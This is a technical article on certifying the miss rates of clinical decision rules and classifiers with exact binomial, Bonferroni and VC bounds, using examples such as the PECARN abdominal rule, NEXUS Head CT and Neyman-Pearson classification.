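Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, measured the effect with a model that lists the objects in a photograph. They chose the threshold with the lowest sum of observed miss rate (the average fraction of objects missed per image) and false-alarm rate, then reported the tightest standard upper bound on the miss rate at that threshold as α. With δ = 10%, the true miss rate exceeded α in 14% of 20,000 simulated calibration sets, whether the sets had 300 or 500 images. The excess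 over δ is modest, but it could be larger for a hospital that tried more combinations before choosing one.

The simplest remedy is to fix a few values of α in advance and divide δ among them. A hospital undecided between miss-rate limits of 5% and 10% can split a δ of 5% equally and calibrate a threshold for each limit at δ = 2.5%. With 200 diseased patients in the calibration data, the threshold may then miss at most three instead of four under the 5% limit, and 11 instead of 12 under the 10% limit. The hospital can compare both results before choosing.

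A hospital that wants complete freedom needs upper bounds that hold for all candidate settings simultaneously. For a finite list, it can calculate an exact bound for each setting with δ divided by the length of the list. For every possible threshold on a single score, it can use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and the population's. The miss rate at a threshold is the cumulative distribution of diseased patients' scores, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

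FNR(t) ≤ observed miss rate at t + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) for every t.

With 200 diseased patients and δ = 5%, the added margin is 8.7 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar inequality for losses that vary by degree, which would give a margin of 10.0 points.

| Misses among 200 | Upper bound for one setting fixed in advance | Upper bound for any of 100 listed settings | Upper bound for any threshold on one score |
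|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 12.2% | 13.7% |

The band for all thresholds cannot certify a 5% limit with 200 diseased patients, even if the rule misses none of them. It adds the same margin at every threshold, although observed miss rates near zero vary much less from sample to sample than those near 50%. At the low miss rates that matter in medicine, a hospital gets better results by listing 100 thresholds in advance and using the corrected exact bounds. With 1,000 diseased patients, the band's margin is 3.9 percentage points, which allows 11 misses under a 5% limit, compared with 38 for a single threshold fixed in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed a band that adapts to the error rate, but it remained very conservative until the sample reached roughly 100,000.

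Nguyen and colleagues also estimate the margin by resampling the calibration data and consider only the range of thresholds the user might choose. In their experiment with 500 images, this kept the miss rate within the reported limit, which was only about one percentage point higher than the invalid one. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate only as samples grow, so a hospital whose rule misses three or four patients has little reason to rely on it.

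## Can a rule be learned and certified on the same patients?

Every certificate so far has relied on diseased patients held out of training, which leaves even fewer cases to learn from when the disease is rare. Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, re-analyzed PECARN's records of 12,044 children with a blow to the torso. Only 203 of them (1.7%) had an abdominal injury that needed urgent treatment, such as surgery or a blood transfusion. Holding out 59 of the 203, the fewest that can certify a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, would remove 29% of the cases available for training. The alternative is to train on all 203 and certify the rule on the same children, using a bound that accounts for every rule the training could have produced.

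### Counting the candidate rules

Suppose a researcher lists H candidate rules before looking at the diseased patients, and training then picks one that misses none of them. Call a rule bad if its true miss rate is above α. A bad rule catches each diseased patient with probability below 1 − α, so it catches n independent patients with probability below (1 − α)ⁿ. The researcher can end up with a bad rule only if at least one bad rule on the list catches all n. The list has at most H bad rules, so the probability of this is at most

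H(1 − α)ⁿ.

If this number is at most δ, the chosen rule has a true miss rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, regardless of how it was chosen. This is the Bonferroni correction applied to every rule that training might return. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the same bound for errors in general and connects it to Occam's razor, because a list of rules is short only if each rule has a short description.

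As an example, take 20 yes-or-no findings and rules of the form "positive if any of these findings is present", with up to five findings per rule. There are 20 rules with one finding, 190 with two, 1,140 with three, 4,845 with four and 15,504 with five, or 21,699 in all. Solving the condition for n gives

n ≥ ln(H/δ) / −ln(1 − α),

which is 254 diseased patients when α and δ are both 5%. If several rules miss none of the 254, the researcher can take the one that clears the most healthy patients.

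The requirement grows slowly, since a list ten times as long needs only 45 more patients. But the lists for flexible models are enormous. Eight yes-or-no splits on 21 findings can form about 28 quadrillion decision trees, according to a formula in *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2004). A tree chosen from these would have to catch all of 797 diseased patients.

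The list must include everything the researcher would have considered. A researcher who starts with 60 findings and drops 40 because they look uninformative among the diseased patients has still searched all 60. Dropping findings because they are common in healthy patients is harmless, since the bound uses only the diseased patients.

### When holding patients out is still better

If a rule chosen from the list of 21,699 missed none of the 203 injured children, its certified miss rate would be at most 6.2%. A researcher who trained a rule on 156 of the children and tested it on the other 47 would get the same limit if it missed none of the 47. Counting rules and holding out patients give the same limit when the held-out share is ln(1/δ) / ln(H/δ), which is 23% here and doesn't depend on n or α. Holding out a larger share gives a tighter limit than counting rules does.

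The comparison therefore depends on the number of candidate rules. With ten, the break-even share is 57%, so using every patient twice is clearly attractive. For the trees with eight splits, the share is only 7%, and few researchers would use every patient twice just to keep that 7% for training.

### Allowing some misses

Often no rule on the list catches everyone. A rule with k misses among n diseased patients can still pass if

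H × P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ) ≤ δ.

The table shows how many diseased patients this takes when α and δ are both 5%.

| Misses | One fixed rule, new patients | Best of 21,699 rules, same patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 254 |
| 1 | 93 | 309 |
| 2 | 124 | 356 |
| 5 | 208 | 478 |

Textbooks usually present a looser version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √( ln(H/δ) / 2n ) to the observed miss rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives both a bound of this kind and the one for rules with no errors. With the Hoeffding bound, certifying a 5% limit for a rule with no misses would require 2,597 diseased patients, ten times as many as the exact calculation requires.

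### Giving short rules a head start

The researcher can divide δ unequally by giving each rule h its own weight w(h), as long as the weights are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. A rule that misses nobody then passes if (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ × w(h). *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* states the Hoeffding version of this result, with ln(1/w(h)) in place of ln H, under the name "Occam's Razor Bound".

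One natural choice gives each rule length a fifth of the total weight, split equally among the rules of that length.

| Findings in the rule | Number of such rules | Patients needed, equal weight per rule | Patients needed, equal weight per length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 254 | 149 |
| 2 | 190 | 254 | 193 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 254 | 228 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 254 | 256 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 254 | 278 |

A two-finding rule now needs 61 fewer patients, while a five-finding rule needs 24 more. The researcher could also give more weight to findings that doctors already trust. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this point about decision trees and warns that weights based on mistaken prior knowledge can loosen the bound instead of tightening it.

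Short rules get a better bound because there are few of them, not because they are more likely to be good. An equally short list of long, peculiar rules would do as well if somebody had written it down beforehand. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that a simpler class of rules builds in stronger assumptions, so its best member may be worse than the best member of a richer class. A researcher cannot determine from theory alone, before seeing data, how simple the class should be.

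### Infinitely many rules

A rule that compares a blood level with a cut-off, or adds up weighted measurements, belongs to an infinite class, so H(1 − α)ⁿ is useless. But many of these rules make the same decisions on a given group of patients, so one can count the different patterns of decisions instead. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) defines as the size of the largest group of patients that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold on a single score has a VC dimension of 1, because it can never clear a high-scoring patient while flagging a low-scoring one. A class of VC dimension V can label n patients in at most (n + 1)^V ways, far fewer than the 2ⁿ conceivable ones.

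The resulting bounds hold for any distribution, but their constants are very large. For a class of VC dimension 1, Scott and Nowak calculate that 97,104 patients, half of them diseased, would be enough to keep both error rates within 20 percentage points of their targets with at least 80% confidence. If the researcher rounds the settings so that only 65,536 distinct rules remain, the number drops to 1,409.

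Rounding is a minor restriction in medicine, where many scores already use whole points. Suppose a score gives each of ten findings 0, 1, 2 or 3 points and calls a patient positive at some total from 1 to 30. There are about 31 million such rules, and one that missed none of 395 diseased patients would have a certified miss rate of at most 5%.

### Neyman-Pearson learning

A researcher who wants few false alarms as well as few misses can train for both with Neyman-Pearson classification, the framework behind the umbrella algorithm. Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel began its theoretical study, and Scott and Nowak tightened their bounds. Scott and Nowak's medical example limits unnecessary treatment and minimizes missed cancers. The mathematics is the same when the rule instead limits misses and minimizes false alarms, as it does here.

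Training looks for the rule with the fewest observed false alarms among those whose observed miss rate is at most α + ε/2. The margin ε is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's observed miss rate is within ε/2 of its true one. For a list of H rules,

ε = √( 2 (ln H + ln(2/δ)) / n ).

The cap is above α because the best rule with a true miss rate of at most α might have an observed rate slightly above α in this sample. The extra ε/2 keeps that rule eligible, which lets Scott and Nowak prove that the chosen rule's false-alarm rate is close to the best possible for the class. However, a rule with an observed miss rate of α + ε/2 may have a true miss rate of α + ε.

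This overshoot is large in small samples. With 254 diseased patients, the 21,699 rules, and α and δ both at 5%, ε is 33 percentage points. Training may then accept a rule that misses 21% of the diseased patients in the sample, and the guarantee is only that its true miss rate is at most 38%. Even with 10,000 diseased patients, the guaranteed limit is 10.2%. Scott and Nowak also derive a limit on the average miss rate over possible training samples. In their example with 256 rules and 1,000 diseased patients, guaranteeing an average of at most 20% requires setting α to 4.3%.

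Later work moved the cap below α. *A survey on Neyman-Pearson classification and suggestions for future research* (Tong, Feng and Zhao, 2016) describes a method by Rigollet and Tong that combines several base classifiers and subtracts a margin from α, so that the true miss rate stays within the limit with high probability. The margin shrinks as the square root of the number of diseased patients grows. But with 20 base classifiers, δ = 5% and a standard loss function, the margin exceeds α, making the cap negative, until there are about 85,600 diseased patients.

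Rigollet and Tong also proved that this type of method cannot always meet a strict limit and also approach the lowest possible false-alarm rate. For example, a class might contain only two rules, one that misses exactly 5% of diseased patients and clears most healthy ones, and another that misses nobody and clears hardly anyone. No sample, however large, can distinguish a miss rate of exactly 5% from one very slightly above it. A method that must respect the 5% limit with high confidence will therefore usually reject the first rule, even though that rule meets the limit and raises far fewer false alarms.

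A hospital should accept the lower specificity, since it needs the limit on misses more. The exact binomial condition already provides a strict cap with a much smaller margin. With 356 diseased patients, for example, the learned rule can be the most specific of the 21,699 rules that miss at most two.

### How G-FIGS is built and checked

Researchers who build interpretable rules rarely use any of these bounds. Nasseri and colleagues designed G-FIGS for data in which groups of patients differ, such as children under two and older children. The method first estimates, from the findings alone, how likely each child is to belong to each age group. It then fits a separate model for each group, using all the children but giving more weight to those who resemble the group. Each model adds up the outputs of a few small decision trees, with at most 16 splits in total, so a doctor can read it.

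Each of ten random splits put 60% of the patients into training, 20% into tuning and 20% into a final test. The test matters because the models performed much better on the training data. One model for abdominal injuries reached 95.1% sensitivity and 50.8% specificity in training. In the test sets, average specificity was 18.8% when sensitivity had to be at least 94%, and 11.7% when it had to be at least 96%.

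Nasseri and colleagues report observed sensitivities, which they obtained by picking the best operating point on the test set itself. Each test set had about 41 of the 203 injured children. A sensitivity of at least 92% allows three misses among 41, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 17.8% on the miss rate for a single threshold on a fixed model. The 98% level allows no misses, but the bound is still 7.0%, and average specificity there was 3.0%. Averaging over ten splits makes the comparison between methods steadier, but the average describes a training method and does not certify any single model. Nasseri and colleagues offer no guarantee on the miss rate and ask for external validation before anyone uses the models.

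### The PECARN abdominal rule

PECARN's rule for abdominal injuries uses seven findings, and a child with none of them is at very low risk. Before anyone paid for a new prospective study, Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether the rule would still work in other patients. They split the PECARN children into a development set with 133 injuries and a validation set with 70, and built several alternative rules for comparison.

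| Rule | Sensitivity in development | Sensitivity in validation |
|---|---|---|
| PECARN rule | 98% | 94% |
| RuleFit | 95% | 97% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% | 90% |
| CART rule list | 94% | 91% |
| CART decision tree | 95% | 84% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% | 71% |

The random forest looked as sensitive as the PECARN rule in development but missed about 20 of 70 injured children in validation. The PECARN rule's smaller drop in sensitivity is less reassuring than it looks, because the original study had not split its sample, so the 70 validation children were probably among those used to derive the rule.

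Kornblith and colleagues also checked which findings were stable, meaning they stay important when an analyst makes different reasonable choices. The three stable findings were signs of trauma to the abdominal wall, abdominal tenderness, and a score below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures alertness. They then tested the rules on 2,188 children from 14 other trauma centers, of whom 62 had an injury needing treatment. The full rule caught 60 of the 62, as did a rule using only the three stable findings.

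In the PECARN data, by contrast, leaving out the other four findings would have missed 11 more injured children. If those four findings accounted for 11 in every 203 cases, a sample of 62 would have only about a 3% chance of including no such case. Some of the findings' apparent value may therefore have been overfitting, since PECARN had selected them for catching those same children. Differences between the two studies' patients could also explain the discrepancy, as the second study did not enroll consecutive patients and included more car accidents.

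A stability analysis can show that a rule is fragile, and the rules ranked in the same order in the PECARN data as in the external data. But the analysis does not quantify how many injuries a rule could miss. Kornblith and colleagues report sensitivities without an upper confidence bound on the miss rate, but their counts are enough to calculate one.

The rule missed six of the 203 injured children in the PECARN data. If the rule had been fixed beforehand, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be just under 6%, but PECARN had chosen the findings using these same children. If the candidates were all rules with up to seven of the 21 features that Nasseri and colleagues used, there were 198,439 of them and the valid bound is 13.5%. There were probably more candidates, because cut-offs such as 14 on the coma scale also had to be chosen. The external test, with two misses among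 62 injured children, gives an upper bound of 9.8%.

Holmes and colleagues later tested the unchanged rule on 7,542 new children, and it identified all 145 who had an injury needing treatment. That gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the miss rate, even though it relies on fewer injured children than PECARN used to derive the rule.

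## How many diseased patients are needed?

Certifying a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 diseased patients, and a limit of 1% requires at least 299. With samples this small, a newly set threshold usually clears fewer healthy people than it could, and a rule fixed in advance often fails its test even when its true miss rate is within the limit.

### The minimum

The lowest threshold that the order-statistic method offers is the lowest score among the n diseased calibration patients. Its true miss rate exceeds α only if none of the n patients belongs to the lowest-scoring fraction α of the diseased population, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ and solving for n gives

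n = ⌈ log δ / log(1 − α) ⌉.

A fixed rule that catches all n diseased patients has to meet the same condition. The table gives the minimum n for δ = 5% and the number of patients a study must enroll on average to find that many cases.

| Permitted miss rate | Diseased patients | Enrolled at 1% prevalence | At 4% | At 10% | At 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 725 | 290 | 182 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 1,475 | 590 | 369 |
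| 2% | 149 | 14,900 | 3,725 | 1,490 | 932 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 7,475 | 2,990 | 1,869 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 59,800 | 14,950 | 5,980 | 3,738 |

Halving α roughly doubles the minimum number of diseased patients. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half, from 59 to 90 when α is 5%.

The preprint in which Tong and colleagues give this formula swaps the patient counts in two examples. The correct minimum is 29 patients for α = 10% and δ = 5%, and 45 for α = 5% and δ = 10%. A hospital that relied on 29 patients for a 5% limit would have a 23% chance of exceeding it instead of 10%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms in factory inspection and gives the correct figures for δ = 5%, which are 29 cases for a 10% limit and 299 for 1%. It also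 calculates the lowest limit that n cases can support, which is 1 − δ^(1/n). At the same δ, 150 cases support a limit of 1.98% at best, and a claim of 1% would have only 78% confidence.

Standard conformal calibration needs far fewer diseased patients, because it limits the miss rate only on average. The miss rate can still exceed that limit for a single calibration set, as Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) show in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They calibrated a model that recognizes nine types of tissue in images of the colon, aiming for 90% coverage. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta law predicts. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared. They conclude that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large.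 That is true if the hospital keeps the standard threshold, but a hospital willing to lower its threshold can have such a guarantee with 59 cases.

### From cases to enrolled patients

The enrollment figures in the table are averages, so about half of all studies of that size would find too few cases. At 1% prevalence, a study needs about 33,000 patients instead of 29,900 to have a 95% chance of finding 299 cases. It can instead keep enrolling until it has 299 cases. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the decision to stop depends only on how many patients have the disease, not on their scores.

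Studies also need to recruit extra patients because some won't provide complete data. Bradley, Hee and colleagues (2022), in *REducing Colonoscopies in patients without significant bowEl DiseasE*, planned a British study of whether a stool test and a urine test together could spare people a colonoscopy. They wanted 200 patients with significant bowel disease. At an expected prevalence of 19%, they needed 1,053 patients with complete data. They expected only 55% to return both samples, so they had to recruit 1,915.

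The 200 cases were chosen to give a confidence interval about five percentage points wide around an expected sensitivity of 97%. That precision is reasonable for an estimate but not enough for a certificate. If the tests missed the expected 3%, or six of the 200 patients, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 5.8%.

In breast screening, a model may score several images from the same examination, and *TRUST* (2026) warns that treating them as separate observations inflates the sample size. Suppose that each of 30 women with cancer contributes two images and the model catches the cancer in all 60 images. Counting images gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the miss rate, while counting women gives 9.5%. *TRUST* therefore uses the highest image score in each examination and certifies the miss rate only per examination.

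### Why one study planned for 368 injuries

*Validation of the sensitivity of the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study* (Mower, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) tested NEXUS Head CT, a rule for head injuries. Under the rule, a patient can go without a scan if they have none of eight findings, which include signs of a skull fracture, persistent vomiting and an age of 65 or more. The study's main outcome was an injury that needed neurosurgical intervention, a category that included deaths from the head injury.

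They wanted the lower 95% confidence limit on sensitivity to be 99% if the rule caught everyone, and calculated that this would take 368 injured patients. The minimum for a 1% miss rate is 299. The difference comes from using a two-sided interval, which allows an error of only 2.5% at the lower end:

log 0.025 / log 0.99 = 367.04, which rounds up to 368.

In the language of certificates, they planned for 97.5% confidence.

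Four California hospitals took almost ten years, from April 2006 to December 2015, to enroll 11,770 patients, of whom 420 (3.6%) needed intervention. The rule caught all 420, and the lower limit of the published interval for sensitivity is 99.1%. The one-sided upper bound on the miss rate is 0.7%. The 69 extra injuries in the plan represent about a year and a half of recruitment at the rate the study found cases.

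Under the plan, a single miss among the 420 would have put the lower limit on sensitivity below 99%. Even a rule with a true miss rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% allowed, would have only a 43% chance of catching all 420. For the broader category of significant injuries on a scan, the rule missed 8 of 767, which gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the miss rate.

The number of cases also fell sharply when Mower and colleagues compared the NEXUS rule with a Canadian one intended for milder injuries. About two-thirds of the patients qualified for the comparison, but only 111 of the 420 who needed intervention did. The NEXUS rule caught all 111, which gives an upper bound of 2.7% on its miss rate in this group. A separate guarantee for each group of patients requires enough cases from that group.

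### Collecting cases separately

Healthy patients provide no information about the miss rate, so a hospital can deliberately collect more diseased patients than would turn up by chance. For example, it could take every case it diagnosed in the past five years and a tenth of the healthy patients from the same period. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, allow for this by treating the diseased and healthy samples as independent draws with sizes fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not depend on the proportion of diseased patients in the data.

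The cases must still be a random sample of the diseased patients on whom the hospital will use the rule. Recruiting from an intensive care unit breaks this condition by over-representing severe cases, which are usually easier to detect. Suppose a rule misses 1% of severe cases and 15% of mild ones, and half of the hospital's diseased patients have severe disease. The true miss rate is 8%. The rule would catch all 59 patients in a representative sample less than 1% of the time, but it would catch all 59 in a sample of severe cases 55% of the time.

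Enrichment saves less work if nobody yet knows who is diseased. A hospital with a reliable register can pull the records of 299 cases, but at 1% prevalence a hospital without one must apply the reference standard to about 30,000 people to find that many.

A hospital that checks mainly the patients with high scores will find plenty of disease but hardly any misses, because these are the patients the rule catches. It can correct for this by weighting each patient by the number of people that patient represents. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests this approach on a model that detects paragraphs about wages, which are rare. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups and weighting the results reduced the spread of the estimated sensitivity from 0.034 to 0.014 over 1,000 repetitions.

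A weighted estimate no longer follows a binomial distribution, so the exact bound doesn't apply to it. The estimate can also look perfect by chance. If two of 5,000 low-scoring patients are diseased and a hospital checks a random 100 of the 5,000, it will find neither of the two 96% of the time, and weighting can't correct for a miss that isn't in the sample.

### Setting a threshold always works, at a price

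Once a hospital has the minimum number of cases, the order-statistic method always returns a certified threshold, unless tied scores leave nobody below it. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) observe in *Targeted test evaluation* that a target for sensitivity alone is usually pointless for a test with an adjustable cut-off, because one can always move the cut-off to meet it. A hospital with few cases beyond the minimum can still get a certified threshold, but its specificity will suffer.

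The loss of specificity is easy to calculate for the two bell curves that Tong and colleagues simulated, whose means are two standard deviations apart. In the table, α = δ = 5%, and the last column gives the range of specificities that nine in ten hospitals would get.

| Diseased calibration patients | Average true miss rate | Specificity at that miss rate | Range across hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
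| 59 | 1.7% | 45% | 13% to 64% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 52% | 37% to 62% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 59% | 54% to 64% |
| Distribution known exactly | 5.0% | 64% | – |

With 59 cases, the threshold depends entirely on the lowest-scoring patient. One unusual presentation can lower the threshold so far that the rule clears hardly anyone, and two hospitals using the same model could get very different thresholds. A better model loses less specificity. If the means are three standard deviations apart, specificity at the average miss rate falls from 91% to 81% with 59 cases, rather than from 64% to 45%.

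A hospital that trains its own model must also decide how to divide its diseased patients between training and calibration. The umbrella algorithm splits them in half, so it needs 118 in total for a 5% limit on the miss rate. Tong, Xia and colleagues suggest trying nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, and choosing the one that gives the fewest false alarms in cross-validation. They note that the guarantee no longer holds if users repeat this choice for every new data set, so they recommend choosing the proportion on one data set and keeping it for all the others. A hospital with only one data set would still have to choose the proportion and calibrate the threshold on the same patients. The harm is probably small, but the hospital can avoid it by choosing the proportion from pilot data or another hospital's records.

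### Testing a fixed rule can fail

When the rule is already fixed, as the PECARN and NEXUS rules are, the hospital counts the misses, and the rule either passes or fails. The hospital can't lower a threshold to get a certificate. The study's power is the chance that a good rule passes. This table shows the power to certify a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

| Diseased patients | Misses allowed | Power if true miss rate is 1% | If 2% | If 3% |
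|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 63% | 28% |
| 311 | 9 | over 99% | 90% | 54% |

A rule with a true miss rate of 2% is well within the limit, yet with 59 cases it fails 70% of the time. A study needs 234 cases for 80% power and 311 for 90%, more than five times the minimum of 59. The required number depends heavily on the rule's true miss rate, which is the quantity the study is meant to estimate.

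Adding diseased patients can lower a study's power. With 92 diseased patients, a rule with a 2% miss rate passes only 16% of the time, about half as often as with 59, because it still can't miss any of them. The 93rd patient allows one miss and raises the chance of passing to 44%. A study should therefore use the smallest number of diseased patients that allows a given number of misses.

The PECARN validation used a much easier test. Ugalde and colleagues required an observed sensitivity of at least 95%, with no condition on its confidence interval, and correctly calculated that 55 injured children would give 90% power if the true sensitivity was 98%. This test allows two misses among the 55, which would give an upper bound of 11.0% on the miss rate, and a rule with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would pass 48% of the time. For the negative predictive value, they did require the one-sided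 95% confidence interval to lie above 99.5%, which needed at least 2,360 children whom the rule classified as negative.

The study enrolled far more than 55 injured children because the plan covered two age groups and a separate rule for abdominal injuries. The team expected to need nearly 24,000 children and at least three years.

Korevaar and colleagues recommend stating the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity in advance and requiring both confidence intervals to lie above them. Their example is a rule for detecting streptococcal throat infections in children. They calculate that a study needs 179 infected children to have 90% power to show that sensitivity is above 85% when it is really 92%. At 35% prevalence, that means enrolling about 511 children. (The paper prints the calculation as 179 × 0.35, but the total is 179 ÷ 0.35.) Such planning is unusual. In a review they cite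 of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, no more than 11% justified their sample size.

### What a bell curve saves

Tong and colleagues wrote that most applications meet the umbrella algorithm's minimum sample size, but a widely used lung cancer data set does not. Only 31 of its 181 patients have mesothelioma, and a 5% limit requires 59 diseased patients for calibration, so even using all 31 would not be enough. Tong, Xia and colleagues use this example to argue for assuming a shape for the distribution.

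If diseased patients' scores follow a bell curve, 5% of them lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. Every patient's score helps to estimate the mean and standard deviation, whereas the order-statistic method relies on the few lowest scores. To allow for errors in both estimates, the hospital sets its cutoff lower, at about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean for 31 cases and 95% confidence. In the two-bell-curve example, this cutoff gives a specificity of about 42%, while the order-statistic method could not clear anyone.

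Tong, Xia and colleagues propose a method for models that add up weighted measurements, assuming that the measurements follow bell curves. In simulations with three measurements and only 20 diseased patients, only this method worked. With more measurements it became too cautious, because it uses a loose upper bound on how much the scores vary. In one simulation with 2,000 measurements, 300 diseased patients and α = δ = 10%, its miss rate never exceeded α in 1,000 runs, but it raised a false alarm for 82% of healthy patients. The order-statistic threshold exceeded α in 7% of runs, within the permitted 10%, and had a false-alarm rate of 25%.

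In *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2021) make the same assumption but use every patient for both training and setting the threshold. Their derivation relies on a central limit theorem, an approximation that improves as samples grow.

Both savings depend on the lower tail of the curve, where a small sample has almost no patients to check it against. Suppose 10% of diseased patients present atypically and have scores like those of healthy people, while the other 90% follow a bell curve centered two standard deviations higher. A hospital that fits a single bell curve to all of them and aims for a 1% miss rate will have a true miss rate close to 2%, and collecting more patients won't help. The assumption is weakest in the lower tail because that is where atypical patients, whom a rule is most likely to miss, tend to fall.

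### Unlabeled patients and selective testing

Hospitals usually have many records of patients who never had the reference test. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) reports that such unlabeled data can make standard conformal calibration less reliant on a large calibration set. For the miss rate, however, an unlabeled patient can't simply be added to the sample of diseased patients, because the missing label is the patient's disease status.

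Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider errors averaged over everyone. They use a model to predict the missing labels, calculate the error rate from those predictions, and use the labeled cases to correct for wrong predictions. In an image-classification test, this made the results less conservative when the predictions were reasonably accurate. But with 130 labeled images, the version based on a normal approximation exceeded its limit 18% of the time, more than the permitted 10%.

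Their exact version for yes-or-no errors is valid at any sample size, but it can't lower the minimum because it divides δ between the unlabeled and labeled data. If 1 percentage point of a 5% allowance goes to the unlabeled data, 4% is left for the labeled data, and the minimum for a 5% limit rises from 59 to at least 63. The method helps in larger samples, where the guesses can account for some of the errors.

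A hospital can also choose which patients get the reference test. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) describes a method that tests each new patient with a probability q that depends on the findings, then divides the observed loss by q to compensate. The method uses the betting approach to e-values, so the hospital can stop at any time. In the paper's experiments, it needed fewer labels than simpler ways of choosing whom to test.

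Their guarantee also covers an average over everyone, but a small change adapts it to the miss rate of a fixed rule. Healthy and untested patients leave the gambler's wealth unchanged, and each diseased patient who gets the test multiplies it by

1 + μ(α − L)/q,

where L is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The wealth can't go below zero, so μ can be at most q/(1 − α), with q taken from the patients whom the rule would clear. The table shows what it takes to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence when the rule misses nobody, using the largest possible bet. It assumes 10% prevalence and 60% specificity.

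| Who gets the reference test | Diseased patients arriving | All patients arriving | Patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 59 | 590 | 590 |
| Everyone the rule clears, and one in ten of the rest | about 80 | about 800 | about 470 |
| One in ten whom the rule clears, and all the rest | 571 | 5,710 | about 2,900 |

The second policy reduces testing by about a fifth, but it reverses ordinary care, where doctors test the patients a rule flags and send the others home. The third policy resembles ordinary care and needs almost ten times as many diseased patients as testing everyone does, because all the misses are among people the hospital rarely tests.

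## Can disease among the patients a rule clears be bounded too?

A doctor about to send a patient home wants to know how likely it is that this patient has the disease. For the whole group of cleared patients, the answer is the false omission rate. A limit on the miss rate does not settle it, because the false omission rate also depends on the specificity and on the prevalence π:

false omission rate = π × FNR / ( π × FNR + (1 − π) × specificity ).

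Suppose a rule misses 20% of diseased patients and has a specificity of 60%. If 10% of patients have the disease, the rule clears 20 diseased and 540 healthy patients out of every 1,000, so the false omission rate is 3.6%. If 1% have it, the rule still misses 20% of diseased patients, but it clears 2 diseased and 594 healthy patients out of every 1,000, so the false omission rate is 0.3%.

When a disease is rare enough, a rule can meet a limit on the false omission rate while missing every patient who has the disease. If 1% of 2,000 patients have the disease, a rule that clears all 2,000 misses 20 cases. Its observed false omission rate is 1%, and the exact 95% upper bound is below 1.5%, which is within Kline's 2% limit.

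### A rule fixed in advance

The exact binomial bound still works if the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Suppose the rule clears m calibration patients, of whom k are diseased. Given m, k follows a binomial distribution whose probability is the rule's false omission rate, so m replaces the number of diseased patients in the calculation, and healthy patients the rule clears now count toward the sample size. A 2% limit requires at least 149 cleared patients, none of them diseased, and the 0.1% limit that many surveyed clinicians wanted requires at least 2,995.

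At its threshold of 3, CoDE-ACS cleared about 6,270 patients in the external cohorts, about 27 of whom were having a heart attack. The upper bound on its false omission rate is therefore about 0.6%, which is well below 2% but six times the maximum the stricter clinicians accept.

This bound applies only where the disease is as common as it was in the calibration data. A hospital that adds cases from a register to its calibration data can still certify the miss rate, but the added cases distort the false omission rate. Likewise, a miss-rate certificate from a clinic with 4% prevalence remains valid at one with 16% if the diseased patients are similar, but a certificate on the false omission rate does not.

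### Why a threshold is harder to set

The miss rate never falls as the threshold rises, but the false omission rate can rise or fall. It falls if disease is less common among the newly cleared patients than among those already cleared. This would not happen across a whole population if the true risk always rose with the score, but a distribution-free guarantee must hold without that assumption.

Even with a well-behaved score, the upper confidence bound falls before it rises. The table shows an invented calibration set at four thresholds.

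| Patients cleared | Diseased among them | Observed false omission rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 2.3% |

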